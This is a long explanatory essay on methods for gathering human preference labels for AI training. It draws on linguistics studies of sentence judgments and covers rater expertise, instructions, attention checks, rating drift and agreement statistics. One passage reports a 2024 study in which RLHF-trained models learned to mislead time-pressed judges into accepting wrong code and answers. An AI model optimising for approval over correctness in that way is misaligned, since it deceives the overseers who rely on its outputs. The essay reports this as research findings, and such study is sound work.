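The rows can't be used to rank the groups because they involve different materials. Chatbot Arena's sample paired a strong model with much weaker ones, and many of those choices were probably as easy as judging the sentences about sushi. GDPval's professionals compared long documents that were often close in quality. As with the journal contrasts, an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how difficult the pairs were.

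The 63% should also be compared with the highest agreement a rater could reach. In a 2020 OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and with their contractors 77% of the time. By the earlier formulas for independent errors, if two equally accurate researchers agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect rater would match a researcher on only 84% of pairs. If Anthropic's researchers were as accurate as OpenAI's, its crowd workers would be right about 69% of the time. The two companies used different materials, so the 69% is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer should always measure agreement among the experts too.

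By 2025, large datasets included judgments from raters chosen for their specialist knowledge. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA recruited people with a suitable background for prompts about coding, science and languages other than English. In MultiPref, released a year earlier, two ordinary crowd workers and two people with relevant expertise judged every pair. Neither approach guarantees agreement, since even the experts on Chinese painting often disagreed.

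### Taste and correctness

Whether an expert should overrule an ordinary rater depends on the question. If raters are asked which tone users find more pleasant, users can't be collectively wrong, and a specialist who disagrees with them is predicting their preferences poorly. Likewise, a linguist can explain why a sentence sounds bad, but if ordinary speakers find it acceptable, the linguist has misjudged their language.

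In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 159 people to compare short passages in the styles of well-known authors, some by trained writers and some by AI. When the AI worked only from a prompt, readers with a graduate education in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, while other readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, both groups moved towards the AI's passages. A developer who collected only the experts' labels in the first case would have taught a model to avoid prose that many of its users liked.

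Developers' employees are in a similar position to the linguists who had read too many odd questions. They see model responses all day and may have stopped noticing a mannerism that irritates newcomers, or grown tired of one that newcomers enjoy. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference labels, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat their taste as the standard. Sometimes only the person receiving a response can judge it. No specialist could have said whether the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* liked being reminded of their own past.

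Whether a response is correct doesn't depend on how many raters prefer it. Untrained raters can still judge correctness well if the fact is easy to look up and they have time to do it. They do badly when checking requires knowledge they lack, because they then have to go by how convincing the response sounds.

In *People over-trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical training to evaluate answers to health questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers and an AI system wrote the rest. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers by accuracy, and participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers.

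The evidence from law is less direct. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on an AI system's advice than on a lawyer's. This shows what persuades people, but not that the AI's advice was worse.

In programming, expertise may not help much without enough time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people with programming experience a few minutes to judge whether a model's code was correct. RLHF did not make the code correct more often, but judges accepted wrong programs more often, by about 18 percentage points. On questions about long texts, the increase was about 24 points. The training rewarded the model for winning approval, which was easier than being correct. Running the code on good tests would have caught many of the programming errors,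 regardless of the judges' expertise.

### When numbers can replace expertise

A crowd of untrained raters can match a specialist if each is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If each rater is right 65% of the time, the majority of nine is right 83% of the time. But if a plausible error misleads most people, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, and adding raters makes the wrong answer look more certain.

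A developer buying training data can compare raters' prices by using the earlier approximation that a label with accuracy p is worth (2p − 1)² perfect labels. A label from a specialist who is right 85% of the time is worth 0.49 of a perfect label, and one from an untrained rater who is right 65% of the time is worth 0.09. The specialist's label is therefore worth about 5.4 of the untrained rater's. It is the better purchase at three times the price, but at ten times the price the developer would do better to have untrained raters label more pairs.

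That calculation applies only to random errors. At 40% accuracy, the formula still gives a positive value of 0.04 because squaring removes the minus sign. But a reward model trained on such labels learns to prefer the wrong response, so the labels aren't worth buying at any price.

### Assigning raters to pairs

A single pair often raises questions of both kinds. A physician can tell whether two answers about a medicine give a safe dose, but a patient knows better which one is easier to understand. The developer should therefore assign raters to questions rather than to whole pairs:

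| What settles the question | Example | Who should judge |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste or needs | Is the tone friendly enough? | People like the intended users |
| A fact that anyone can look up | Does water boil at 70 °C on Everest? | Untrained raters with a source and time to check it |
| A test that a machine can run | Does the program sort the list? | The test, with a programmer to check that it covers enough cases |
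| Specialist knowledge | Are these two medicines safe together? | Specialists with time to check |

When a pair needs both kinds of judgment, specialists should first mark any serious errors. If neither response has one, users should choose between them. If only one response has a serious error, it should lose, however pleasant it is to read. The evidence on sentences and studies of what untrained people miss support this division, but no experiment described here has compared a reward model trained on labels collected this way with one trained on ordinary labels.

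A small pilot can show whether a subject needs specialists. The developer could have two specialists and several untrained raters independently judge 200 pairs from that subject. If untrained raters match a specialist about as often as the specialists match each other, they are probably good enough, though with 200 pairs each agreement rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The developer should calculate the rates separately for easy and hard pairs, or high agreement on the easy pairs will hide low agreement on the hard ones. The developer should also plant errors in some pairs, in case the specialists and the untrained raters miss the same kinds of error.

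In subjects where the pilot shows a gap, specialists need not judge every pair. One specialist can skim a large batch and flag the pairs that look likely to mislead an untrained rater, as Linzen and Oseki did with published sentences. Other specialists can then judge the flagged pairs in full. They should also judge a random sample of the unflagged pairs, without knowing which pairs were flagged, so the developer can estimate how many misleading pairs the first specialist missed.

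## Instructions, training and attention

Developers use the word "training" for three different ways of preparing raters after assigning them to pairs. Explaining the task means telling raters what question to answer. Practice with feedback lets raters try the response options and lets the developer see whether they have understood. Teaching a standard means telling raters which answers are right. Developers often do all three. Linguists explain the task and give practice, but they avoid teaching a standard because they want to know how sentences sound to people who haven't been taught one.

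### Explaining the task

In 1961 Archibald Hill asked ten people, including three linguists and several English professors, to reject ungrammatical sentences and accept grammatical ones. According to Schütze, Hill apparently didn't define the terms or give examples. All ten rejected *Those man left early*, but six accepted *The child seems sleeping*. Two people rejected *I never heard a green horse smoke a dozen oranges* but changed their minds when someone pointed out that it was true. Another linguist, Guy Carden, found a speaker who rejected every command because he would have added *please*.

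Detailed instructions can prevent much of the inconsistency in people's answers. Robert Bley-Vroman and colleagues got highly inconsistent answers in pilot studies with minimal instructions, but 90% agreement in their main experiment, which had fuller instructions with examples. The pilots and the experiment may have differed in other ways too, so the instructions may not account for the whole gain.

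By contrast, an experiment by Wayne Cowart in the 1990s found that changing the instructions had little effect. He gave two groups the same sentences. One group judged whether the sentences were well formed enough for a student's term paper. The other was told that there were no right or wrong answers and reported personal reactions. Schütze and Sprouse report that the pattern across sentence types was essentially the same in both groups. The average rating shifted significantly for only one type, so the stricter wording didn't lower ratings generally. Schütze suggests that people may know only one way to judge a sentence and use it whatever the instructions, but he adds that the results might differ for other types of sentence.

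A later experiment supports that caution. In *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019) had each person rate 30 sentences for how natural they sounded and 30 others for whether they followed the rules of English, however ugly or senseless they were. They chose types of sentence that should get different answers to the two questions. On a scale from 0 to 5, sentences with agreement errors like *The key to the cabinets are on the table* averaged about 3 for naturalness and between 2.1 and 2.4 for following the rules. Sentences with one clause nested inside another, like the one about the man, the woman and the child, averaged 1.4 for naturalness and 1.8 for following the rules.

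These shifts were modest, and the sentence types stayed in roughly the same order, so a single underlying impression could explain both sets of ratings. The instructions also didn't help people notice the fault in sentences like *More people have been to Russia than I have*. When people had to consider only the rules, they rated such sentences slightly higher, at 3.3 instead of 3.0, and their ratings of well-formed comparisons rose by the same amount. Telling people what to look for doesn't ensure that they can see it, so a developer who adds "check for factual errors" to the instructions may find that raters still miss the wrong boiling point in the long Everest answer.

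Schütze advises that instructions name both the reasons that should count against a sentence and those that shouldn't. The examples should include a good sentence with an irrelevant fault, such as being meaningless, and a bad one with an irrelevant virtue, such as being easy to understand. None of the examples should contain the construction under study. He also warns against instructions so long that only an unusually patient person would read them.

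Labelers should know what their work is for, because otherwise they guess. Sidney Greenbaum and Randolph Quirk gave the same recorded language test to two groups of students, one supervised by strangers in white coats and the other by the students' own professors. The group supervised by strangers followed the instructions more strictly, and interviews suggested that the two groups had different ideas about the test's purpose. Developers can explain how the labels will be used without revealing which response they expect to win.

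### Guidelines for preference raters

Instructions probably matter more for preference labels than for acceptability judgments, because raters have to weigh several qualities against one another. A rater who notices the error in the long Everest answer still has to decide whether a clear explanation makes up for it, and the guidelines can settle that.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people to choose the answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that a more personal one was better. These neutral instructions mattered because the study was testing whether people like personalization. When the chatbot was told to use personal memories wherever possible, people preferred its answer in 34.6% of comparisons and an answer written without memories in 49.3%. Instructions that praised personal detail could have hidden this preference.

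Guidelines can also change within a project. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful rater who followed both sets of guidelines could give the Everest pair opposite labels. In 2022, Anthropic largely let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Comparing the two companies' agreement rates can't show which approach is better, because the rates come from different materials.

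A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups of raters the same response pairs with different guidelines, as Cowart did with sentences. None of these projects ran such a test, so the expectation that the wording of guidelines matters more for response pairs is an inference.

### Practice and anchors

People need a few items to settle into a task. Greenbaum had 48 people rate four sentences, such as *Sophia Loren was seen by the people while enjoying herself*, with two people for each of the 24 possible orders. Whichever sentence came first got significantly lower ratings than the others. Schütze points out that Greenbaum gave no warm-up items, which might have removed the effect.

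Schütze and Sprouse describe a common remedy, which is to start with five to ten practice items that cover the full range of quality. These look like all the other items, so raters don't know that the researcher will ignore their answers to these items. For a Likert scale, researchers also often anchor the lowest and highest points, and sometimes the middle, with sample sentences.

Practice also gives the researcher a chance to correct misunderstandings. Schütze suggests having people think aloud during a few trials, so that the researcher can step in if someone is judging by the wrong criterion. In a 1979 study of long compound nouns, John Carroll showed people sample sentences with their ratings, discussed the reasons for the ratings and invited questions. Langsford and colleagues gave a quiz in which people had to pick the right description of a "grammatical" sentence and of an "acceptable"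 one. Anyone who failed went back to the start of the instructions.

The quiz gives participants feedback on whether they understand the question, but not on their ratings. In Carroll's discussion, participants hear why a sentence deserves a 2, so they also learn something about what the researcher thinks is bad. Schütze allows practice sentences of the type under study as long as the experimenter offers no opinion of them.

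A developer can copy most of this. Raters could start with about ten ordinary pairs, some with a clear winner and some close. Anchors seem especially useful for graded comparisons, where raters have to guess what "much better" means. For HelpSteer3-Preference, two companies' raters used the strength labels differently, and shared anchor pairs might have narrowed the gap. The anchors should be pairs whose relative quality is beyond dispute, or raters will learn the developer's taste along with the scale.

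### How judgments change during a session

In the 1980s, Hiroshi Nagata found that people rated sentences lower after studying them repeatedly, although linguists have long suspected that bad sentences start to sound better with repetition. He had people rate 48 Japanese sentences, then showed them each sentence nine times in a row, for three seconds each time, while they thought about whether it was grammatical. On the tenth showing they rated it again. Ratings of both good and bad sentences fell, and they were still lower when he tested the same people four months later. Rating all the sentences a second time without the repeated showings had no such effect, so the cause was probably the prolonged scrutiny. The effect disappeared when Nagata put the sentences in a context, and it didn't occur with blatant errors.

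Later experimenters showed people many different sentences of the same type, and they often found that ratings rose. They disagreed about which types improve, including questions like *What did you make the claim that John bought?*

*Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, by Brown, Fanselow and colleagues, offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its first experiment, 48 German speakers rated 372 sentences in six blocks of 62. Some sentences were questions with two question words, and others were fillers at six levels of quality. Each kind appeared equally often in every block. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the questions averaged 0.31 points higher in the later blocks than in the first. Ratings of the middling fillers rose too, though these sentences had nothing in common except their quality. Nearly all the change came right after the first block, and the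 ratings then levelled off well below the top of the scale. Experiments in English had similar results.

If Brown and colleagues are right, people become more generous to any sentence in the middle of the range, perhaps as they get used to the scale, rather than learning to accept a particular construction. This needn't contradict Nagata, whose participants studied one sentence at a time for flaws. Ratings rose despite nine practice sentences, so a short warm-up may not remove the effect. Researchers should still spread every kind of item evenly over the session.

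This drift probably affects preference choices less than ratings, ties and strength labels, because a rater judges both responses at the same time and any added generosity would lift both. If raters spend their first day on coding prompts and their second on health questions, a difference in average scores between the subjects could be due to the order of work alone.

Participants can also get tired. Carden observed that after a while all sentences begin to sound alike. In Carroll's study, people judged the same sentences twice, and fewer of the differences between sentence types were significant the second time. In *Identifying Non-Cooperative Participation in Web-Based Elicitation of Acceptability Judgments*, Pieper, Börner and Kiss treat about 100 items as the upper limit for a questionnaire. Brown and colleagues used far more items, in sessions of about an hour with breaks between blocks,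 and their average ratings held steady, though individual answers can become more erratic without changing the average.

The limit of 100 sentences doesn't apply to preference rating, because a pair of long responses takes much more reading than a sentence and some raters do the work for weeks. A developer can find a suitable limit by showing raters a few pairs twice early in a shift and a few other pairs twice late in it. If raters contradict themselves more often on the late pairs, the shift is too long.

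### How common careless raters are

Online raters work unobserved and often earn more by working faster. Häussler and Juzek's *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks* collects several estimates of how many don't do the task properly. In their own experiments on sentences, the share reached 14.1%. An earlier study by Sprouse put it at 11–16%, depending on whether non-native speakers and people who didn't finish are counted. A study of another kind of online work put it as high as 57%.

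The exclusion rate depends heavily on the criteria used. Langsford and colleagues excluded 135 of their 324 recruits (42%) for reasons including very fast completion and unexpected answers to check sentences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other irregularities.

The cost of carelessness is easy to calculate if careless raters guess. Suppose a share p of attentive raters prefer response A and a share g of all raters pick at random. Half of the guessers choose A, so the observed share is

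(1 − g)p + g/2

Subtracting one half gives

observed margin = (1 − g)(p − 0.5)

The margin over an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − g. The required number of choices grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the sample must grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − g)². With 20% guessers, a 70% preference appears as 66%, and the sample must be about 1.56 times as large. The earlier sample-size formula gives a slightly larger increase, from 47 choices to 75, because answers also vary more as the split gets closer to even.

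Removing the guessers costs less than outvoting them. If a check caught every guesser and nobody else, the developer would need only enough recruits to replace them:

| Share who guess | Sample needed if guessers stay in | Sample needed if checks remove them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 times | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 1.56 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 2.04 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

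At 20%, a perfect check reduces the number of recruits needed from 75 to 59. A check that also removes many attentive people could eliminate this small saving.

For training data, the share of careless labels matters more than the share of careless raters, because one careless rater may label thousands of pairs. If 20% of all labels are guesses, the effect is the same as reversing 10% of all labels, which barely reduced accuracy in Wu's experiments.

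Random guessing is the least harmful form of carelessness. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading adds a consistent error that collecting more labels won't cancel. With ratings, even random answers pull the averages of very good and very bad items towards the middle.

### Checks that catch carelessness

Häussler and Juzek recommend checking how long each judgment took and how people rated sentences of known quality. Total time is a poor way to detect cheating, because experienced cheats switch between several jobs at once. If someone answers nine questions in 0.3 seconds each and leaves the tenth open for a minute, the average is a plausible-looking 6.3 seconds, but the median is 0.3.

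They advise against using agreement with other raters to detect carelessness. Careless people won't stand out if there are many of them, and attentive people also disagree about sentences. Commands such as "click on the upper left corner" stop automated programs, but a practised human cheat can easily spot them.

Pieper and colleagues add that such commands may insult honest people. They prefer items that look like the rest of the questionnaire. One of their items is a German dialogue about whom Uwe has fired, with a mistake near the end like the one in "I hope it not was Ben". Anyone who reads to the end should notice it. An equivalent for preference labels would be two nearly identical responses, one with a nonsensical sentence in its last paragraph.

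The number of checks matters as much as their content. Someone guessing on eight checks with two options each has a 64% chance of getting at least four right, so a pass mark of four does little to exclude guessers. Pieper and colleagues recommend a pass mark of seven, which a guesser has only a 3.5% chance of reaching. They allow one mistake because attentive people make mistakes too. If an attentive person has a 5% chance of failing each check, a pass mark of seven excludes about 6% of attentive people, while requiring all eight excludes 34%.

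Preventing careless answers works better than paying for them and then excluding them. Häussler and Juzek added a warning that popped up when someone repeatedly answered within 0.4 seconds, too fast to read even the shortest sentence in their experiment. The first message was friendly, and the next warned participants that their work might not be approved. The share of careless participants fell from 11% to 3–4%. For response pairs, the threshold should depend on length, since nobody can read two 300-word answers in five seconds.

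### Excluding people for unexpected answers

A check should detect inattention without penalizing an unusual opinion. Langsford and colleagues included two check sentences, *Sarah expected to get a good grade* and *Him would have been fired*. They excluded anyone who didn't rate the first in the top two of six options and the second in the bottom two. That removed people who called the second sentence "possibly not grammatical", an answer on the correct side of the scale. 108 people failed at least one check. Many were probably careless, but a rule that excludes people for missing either of two items can't distinguish them from people who were attentive but hesitant.

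Excluding raters who fail attention checks is riskier when the checks resemble the research question. Suppose 60 of 100 attentive raters prefer concise answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. The developer uses check pairs in which the concise answer is supposed to be obviously better. If the checks exclude 10% of the raters who prefer concise answers and 50% of those who prefer detailed ones, 54 and 20 remain. The exclusions alone raise the measured preference for concise answers from 60% to 73%. They also raise agreement among the remaining raters, so the data look cleaner.

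Schütze raises the same objection to screening people for their ability to judge reliably, because screening might systematically exclude a relevant class of judgments. Mahowald and colleagues' exclusion rule also carries this risk.

Pieper and colleagues propose testing check items on separate raters beforehand instead of trusting the designer's intuition. The developer should also keep tests of attention separate from tests of knowledge. An attentive rater may not know that 85 °C is the wrong boiling point on Everest. If a rater misses that error, the developer should send factual questions to someone else but need not discard the rater's judgments of tone.

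The developer should write down the exclusion rules before seeing which response is ahead, then report the results with and without the excluded people. If the winner changes, the result depends on the exclusions, and the developer needs to find out who was excluded.

### Raters who use AI tools

A rater can now paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that a third or more of the crowd workers they hired to summarize medical abstracts used a language model. Using one to choose between two responses takes even less effort, but the estimate is old and concerns writing, so it doesn't show how many preference raters use language models today.

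Checks for carelessness are poorly suited to catching annotators who use a language model to produce their labels. A capable model detects misplaced words and nonsensical sentences, and the time an annotator spends copying text back and forth can look like reading time. The model's labels may even be more consistent than a person's.

A language model's judgments may still be wrong about what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that was given the person's question and memories predicted the person's strong preferences only 59.6% of the time. It also chose the response that used memories much more often than people did. If raters had delegated their judgments to such a model, the study could have overestimated how much people like personalization.

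Delegated labels also contain less information than the same number of independent labels, because raters who use the same model share its mistakes. If three of ten raters copy one model's answer, their votes amount to a single vote with triple weight. The effective number of votes is then 10² / (7 × 1² + 3²), or 6.25.

The problem also affects the validation of AI judges. Suppose a model matches attentive people on 70% of pairs, but 20% of the "human" labels are copies of the model's choices. Its measured agreement is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%, or 76%, so the developer would trust it too much.

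The guidelines should let raters use tools to check facts but not to choose the winner. A blanket ban would be a mistake, because a careful rater should often look up a boiling point or run a program. In a later study of summaries, Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved the use of language models by asking workers not to use them and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. That still leaves a good deal of undetected use, so developers who need human preferences also need to give raters enough pay and time to read the responses themselves.

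### Agreement bought by training

Raters can be trained to agree on any rule, even one that makes their labels less accurate. Yet training often aims to make raters agree, and the developer may then cite their agreement as evidence of good labels. Suppose two raters each judge 75% of pairs correctly and make independent errors, so they agree on 62.5% of pairs. The developer then teaches them always to choose the longer response, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. They now agree on every pair, but their accuracy has fallen to 60%.

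Real guidelines are subtler, but they can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries, the researchers gave contractors detailed instructions and regular feedback to bring their judgments into line with the researchers' own. The training may well have taught contractors to notice real faults in a summary. But because it aimed to produce agreement with the researchers, the high agreement that followed isn't independent evidence that the researchers' standard was right.

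Selecting raters for agreement with researchers also doesn't guarantee that they will agree with one another. OpenAI's screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened ones did. Training can also make raters within a group agree while making groups differ. If the two companies behind HelpSteer3-Preference did train their raters differently, raters at each company could have agreed closely with their colleagues but meant something different by "better" than raters at the other company.

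Carden described two interview studies whose clear patterns almost vanished when researchers repeated them with questionnaires. He thought the interviewers had explained the task better and corrected misunderstandings, but Schütze notes that they may instead have influenced the answers. Carden's follow-up interviews with questionnaire respondents supported his view, because he found that people had often misread the sentences in ways unrelated to the question. Even so, he considered interviews suspect until someone had measured interviewer bias.

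None of the agreement rates for preference labels mentioned here compares the same raters before and after training, and even that comparison wouldn't show whether training had improved their judgment or taught them the developer's taste. Finding out requires a measure that the training didn't teach. If the training was meant to help raters find factual errors, they should find more planted mistakes in new pairs on subjects it didn't cover. If it was meant to improve judgments of tone, their choices should match those of untrained users more often. If raters agree more with each other but less with users, they have probably learned the developer's taste.

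The objection has less force when the developer is entitled to set the standard. Whether a chatbot should give a medical dose without a warning is partly a matter of policy, which users' preferences don't settle. The raters' job is then to apply the policy consistently, and their agreement with the people who wrote it is a fair measure of how well they do that. The developer should store those labels separately from labels that record what people liked. If the developer trains one reward model on both kinds without distinguishing them, nobody can later tell how much of a response's score came from company rules and how much from users' wishes.

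## Disagreement between raters

Attentive raters who understand the instructions still disagree. Suppose Anna chooses the short Everest answer and Ben chooses the long one, which wrongly gives 85 °C. Ben may have clicked the wrong button, he may not know the figure is wrong, or he may know and care more about the explanation. His label is the same in all three cases, but a developer would want to discard it in the first, correct it in the second and perhaps keep it in the third.

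### Asking the same people again

The simplest way to test whether a disagreement is due to chance is to show a rater the same pair again later, because people seldom make the same slip twice. If raters often change their own answers, at least that much of the disagreement between them is probably chance, because two people can hardly agree with each other more often than one person agrees with himself. Any extra disagreement between people must come from lasting differences. In sentence ratings, these could be differences in scale use, dialect or taste. Langsford and colleagues isolated scale use by checking how much of the extra disagreement z-scores removed. A plain choice involves no rating scale, so lasting differences there more likely come from knowledge or taste.

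For choices, we can state this exactly. Let p be the probability that a given rater chooses response A each time the pair comes up. If the rater's two answers are independent, then on average

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across raters

If every rater has the same p, the variance is zero and raters agree with one another as often as with themselves. The more p differs between raters, the more their agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with one another.

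Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it in a retest, which hides noise, while a long delay gives them time to change their minds. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same response 68% of the time overall. Each pair drew on the rater's own past conversations, so nobody else could judge it, and we can't compare the 68% with agreement between different raters.

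### Stable averages from unstable people

A Dutch experiment shows that individual judgments can vary a lot while their average hardly changes. Ninety-one native speakers rated how familiar they found 79 short phrases, including the Dutch for "in the garden" and "around the entrance". They rated the same phrases again 4 to 15 days later, without having been told that the task would be the same. Some used a seven-point scale, some used magnitude estimation and some switched between the two. Consistency did not differ significantly between these groups.

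The average ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. Individuals' ratings correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.70 on average, ranging from −0.31 to 0.90. Among the people who used the seven-point scale twice, 49% of ratings stayed the same, 31% moved by one point and 10% moved by more than two.

The researchers expected people to differ more from one another than from their earlier selves. They compared each person's first ratings with their own second ratings and with the group's average second ratings. Eight people matched themselves significantly better, 19 matched the average significantly better, and the other 64 showed no significant difference. These counts are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem, because the average contains much less noise than one person's ratings and so has an advantage in the comparison. If everyone shared the same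 underlying sense of the phrases, a person with a self-correlation of 0.70 should correlate with a noise-free average at about √0.70, or 0.84. Most people should then have matched the average clearly better than themselves. Most did not, so their judgments probably differed in lasting ways as well as through noise.

The researchers conclude that almost all such variation is information about the speaker. They think people learn a phrase by encountering it, so its familiarity to one person is a range, and each rating is a sample from that range. On the seven-point scale, ratings of rare phrases varied more between people and between sessions, which fits the theory because some people encounter a rare phrase often and others almost never. The pattern did not appear in the magnitude estimates.

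The linguist Sam Featherston takes the opposite view, that every judgment contains error, that researchers shouldn't compare individuals, and that averaging cancels the errors. Both views predict stable averages, so the Dutch correlations don't support one over the other. The claim that unexplained variation is information is also hard to refute, because someone might always explain the variation later. For practical purposes, a developer can test whether a rater's departures from the average predict that rater's choices on other pairs.

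### Giving each rater and each pair a deviation

A mixed-effects model estimates an average preference while letting every rater and every pair deviate from it. Suppose several raters compare a new model's responses with an old model's. For rater i and pair j, the model could be

log-odds of choosing the new model = β + γs + u_i + v_j + w_ij

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| β | The average preference for the new model |
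| γs | The effect of screen position, with s = ½ if the new model's response comes first and −½ if it comes second |
| u_i | Rater i's general leaning towards or away from the new model, perhaps because of its style |
| v_j | How much better or worse than usual the new model did on pair j |
| w_ij | Rater i's particular reaction to pair j, as when a chemist notices an error that others miss |

Suppose β is 0.4 and the new model did somewhat worse than usual on a pair, with v = −0.5. If we ignore position and particular reactions, a rater with a leaning of +0.8 has log-odds of 0.7 of choosing the new model, and chooses it 67% of the time. A rater with a leaning of −0.8 has log-odds of −0.9 and chooses it 29% of the time.

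The statistical model treats each kind of deviation as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. It therefore pulls its estimates for raters with few labels towards the average. A rater who chose the new model all five times gets a moderate positive leaning, since five choices are weak evidence that a rater never prefers the old one. If each rater judges each pair only once, the statistical model can't separate w from chance, and many analyses leave w out.

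*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a simple statistical model with only an average, a deviation for each rater and a deviation for each pair. Seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories on five qualities and overall. Raters varied more than pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations of question and language models. The median rater variance was 0.38, a standard deviation of about 0.62. On an otherwise even pair, a rater whose tendency to choose the favoured model was one standard deviation above average would choose it 65% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below average would choose it 35% of the time.

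In one comparison, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 overall choices against GPT-4o. If the choices had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 52% to 68%, a significant preference. Allowing for these rater and pair deviations widened it to 43% to 78%, which includes an even split. The choices came from only seven raters and 20 pairs, so another seven raters might well have preferred GPT-4o.

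The rater term u has a clear meaning here because "new" and "old", or "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o", mean the same on every pair. In most preference data, A and B are arbitrary labels, and u would record only a habit of choosing one side of the screen. To capture taste, the model needs a feature of the responses:

log-odds of choosing A = r_A − r_B + (θ + b_i)(a_A − a_B)

As in Ferrara and colleagues' bias correction, a indicates whether a response has a feature such as greater length, and θ is how much raters like that feature on average. The new term b_i is how much more rater i likes the feature than the average rater does.

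### Hard items or different standards

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used models of this kind to separate difficult items from differing raters. Their data came from four people who judged whether one statement followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explained each decision. People disagree on such questions more than one might expect. In an example from *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 82 people thought "Advances in electronics come in waves" followed from a sentence about technological advances in general, 17 thought it neither followed nor conflicted, and one saw a contradiction.

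Two months later, the four people judged all the labels and explanations again without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues could therefore define an error either as a departure from the consensus or as a label that the same person later rejected. Under the first definition, error rates varied much more between items than between people, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in log-odds. They varied far more between people (1.19) than between items (0.05) under the second. With only four people, the estimates of variation between people are very rough.

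Another proposal is to look at who accepts whose labels. If raters doubt everyone's labels for an item, the item is probably hard. If some raters regularly accept one another's labels and reject those of others, they probably apply different standards. Nobody in the work described here has tried this on preference labels, but developers could. Raters could give a one-sentence reason for some choices and later review a mixed set of reasons, including their own. If a rater rejects their own reason for choosing an answer, the label was a mistake by their own standards.

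### What an agreement figure hides

Two raters who choose at random between A and B will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. If both raters choose A half the time and agree on 80% of pairs, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.6. If both choose A 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a κ of −0.11.

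In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when chatbots should apply a user's remembered preferences, the first rater accepted all 200 pairs and the second accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but κ was 0. On another question, the same two raters agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments, and κ was 0.985. The κ values differed because both answers were common on that question, while almost every pair passed the first check. The κ of 0 doesn't mean the raters were careless, but with only one rejection, the data can't show whether they would recognize a bad pair.

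Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement, such as "A much better" against "B much better", more heavily than a small one. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. All these agreement statistics depend on how readily raters call ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same answer in only 44% of cases but contradicted each other in only 10%.

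Low agreement between individuals also doesn't make their average useless. In the study of short stories, two readers agreed 53.9% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.070. If r is the reliability of one person's answers as a measure of the group's view, the average of n people has a reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.07, averaging five readers gives a reliability of 0.27, matching the reported figure. Reaching 0.8 would take about 53 readers. With that many, a developer could measure the average opinion of these stories quite precisely, but that average would predict any one reader's choice poorly.

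The paper attributes the low agreement to readers' different priorities. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed at least one of the five qualities (κ of 0.47 to 0.83), which rules out random clicking. But readers answered all six questions about a pair together, so a passing impression could have shaped every answer. Nobody judged a pair twice, so we don't know whether the priorities would last. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. For any one question, about one of the 60 pairs would get a unanimous vote by chance, so three is weak evidence that clear differences in quality produced the agreement.

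### Why raters prefer different responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, made an early and detailed attempt to classify the causes. They obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which the datasets' creators had previously released only in combined form. Raters favoured opposite responses, with at least one preference stronger than slight, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and marked every cause that seemed to apply:

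| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. In a typical disagreement, the question was whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace. One response took 356 words to list the considerations, and the other took 53 to say that it depends on the recipient.

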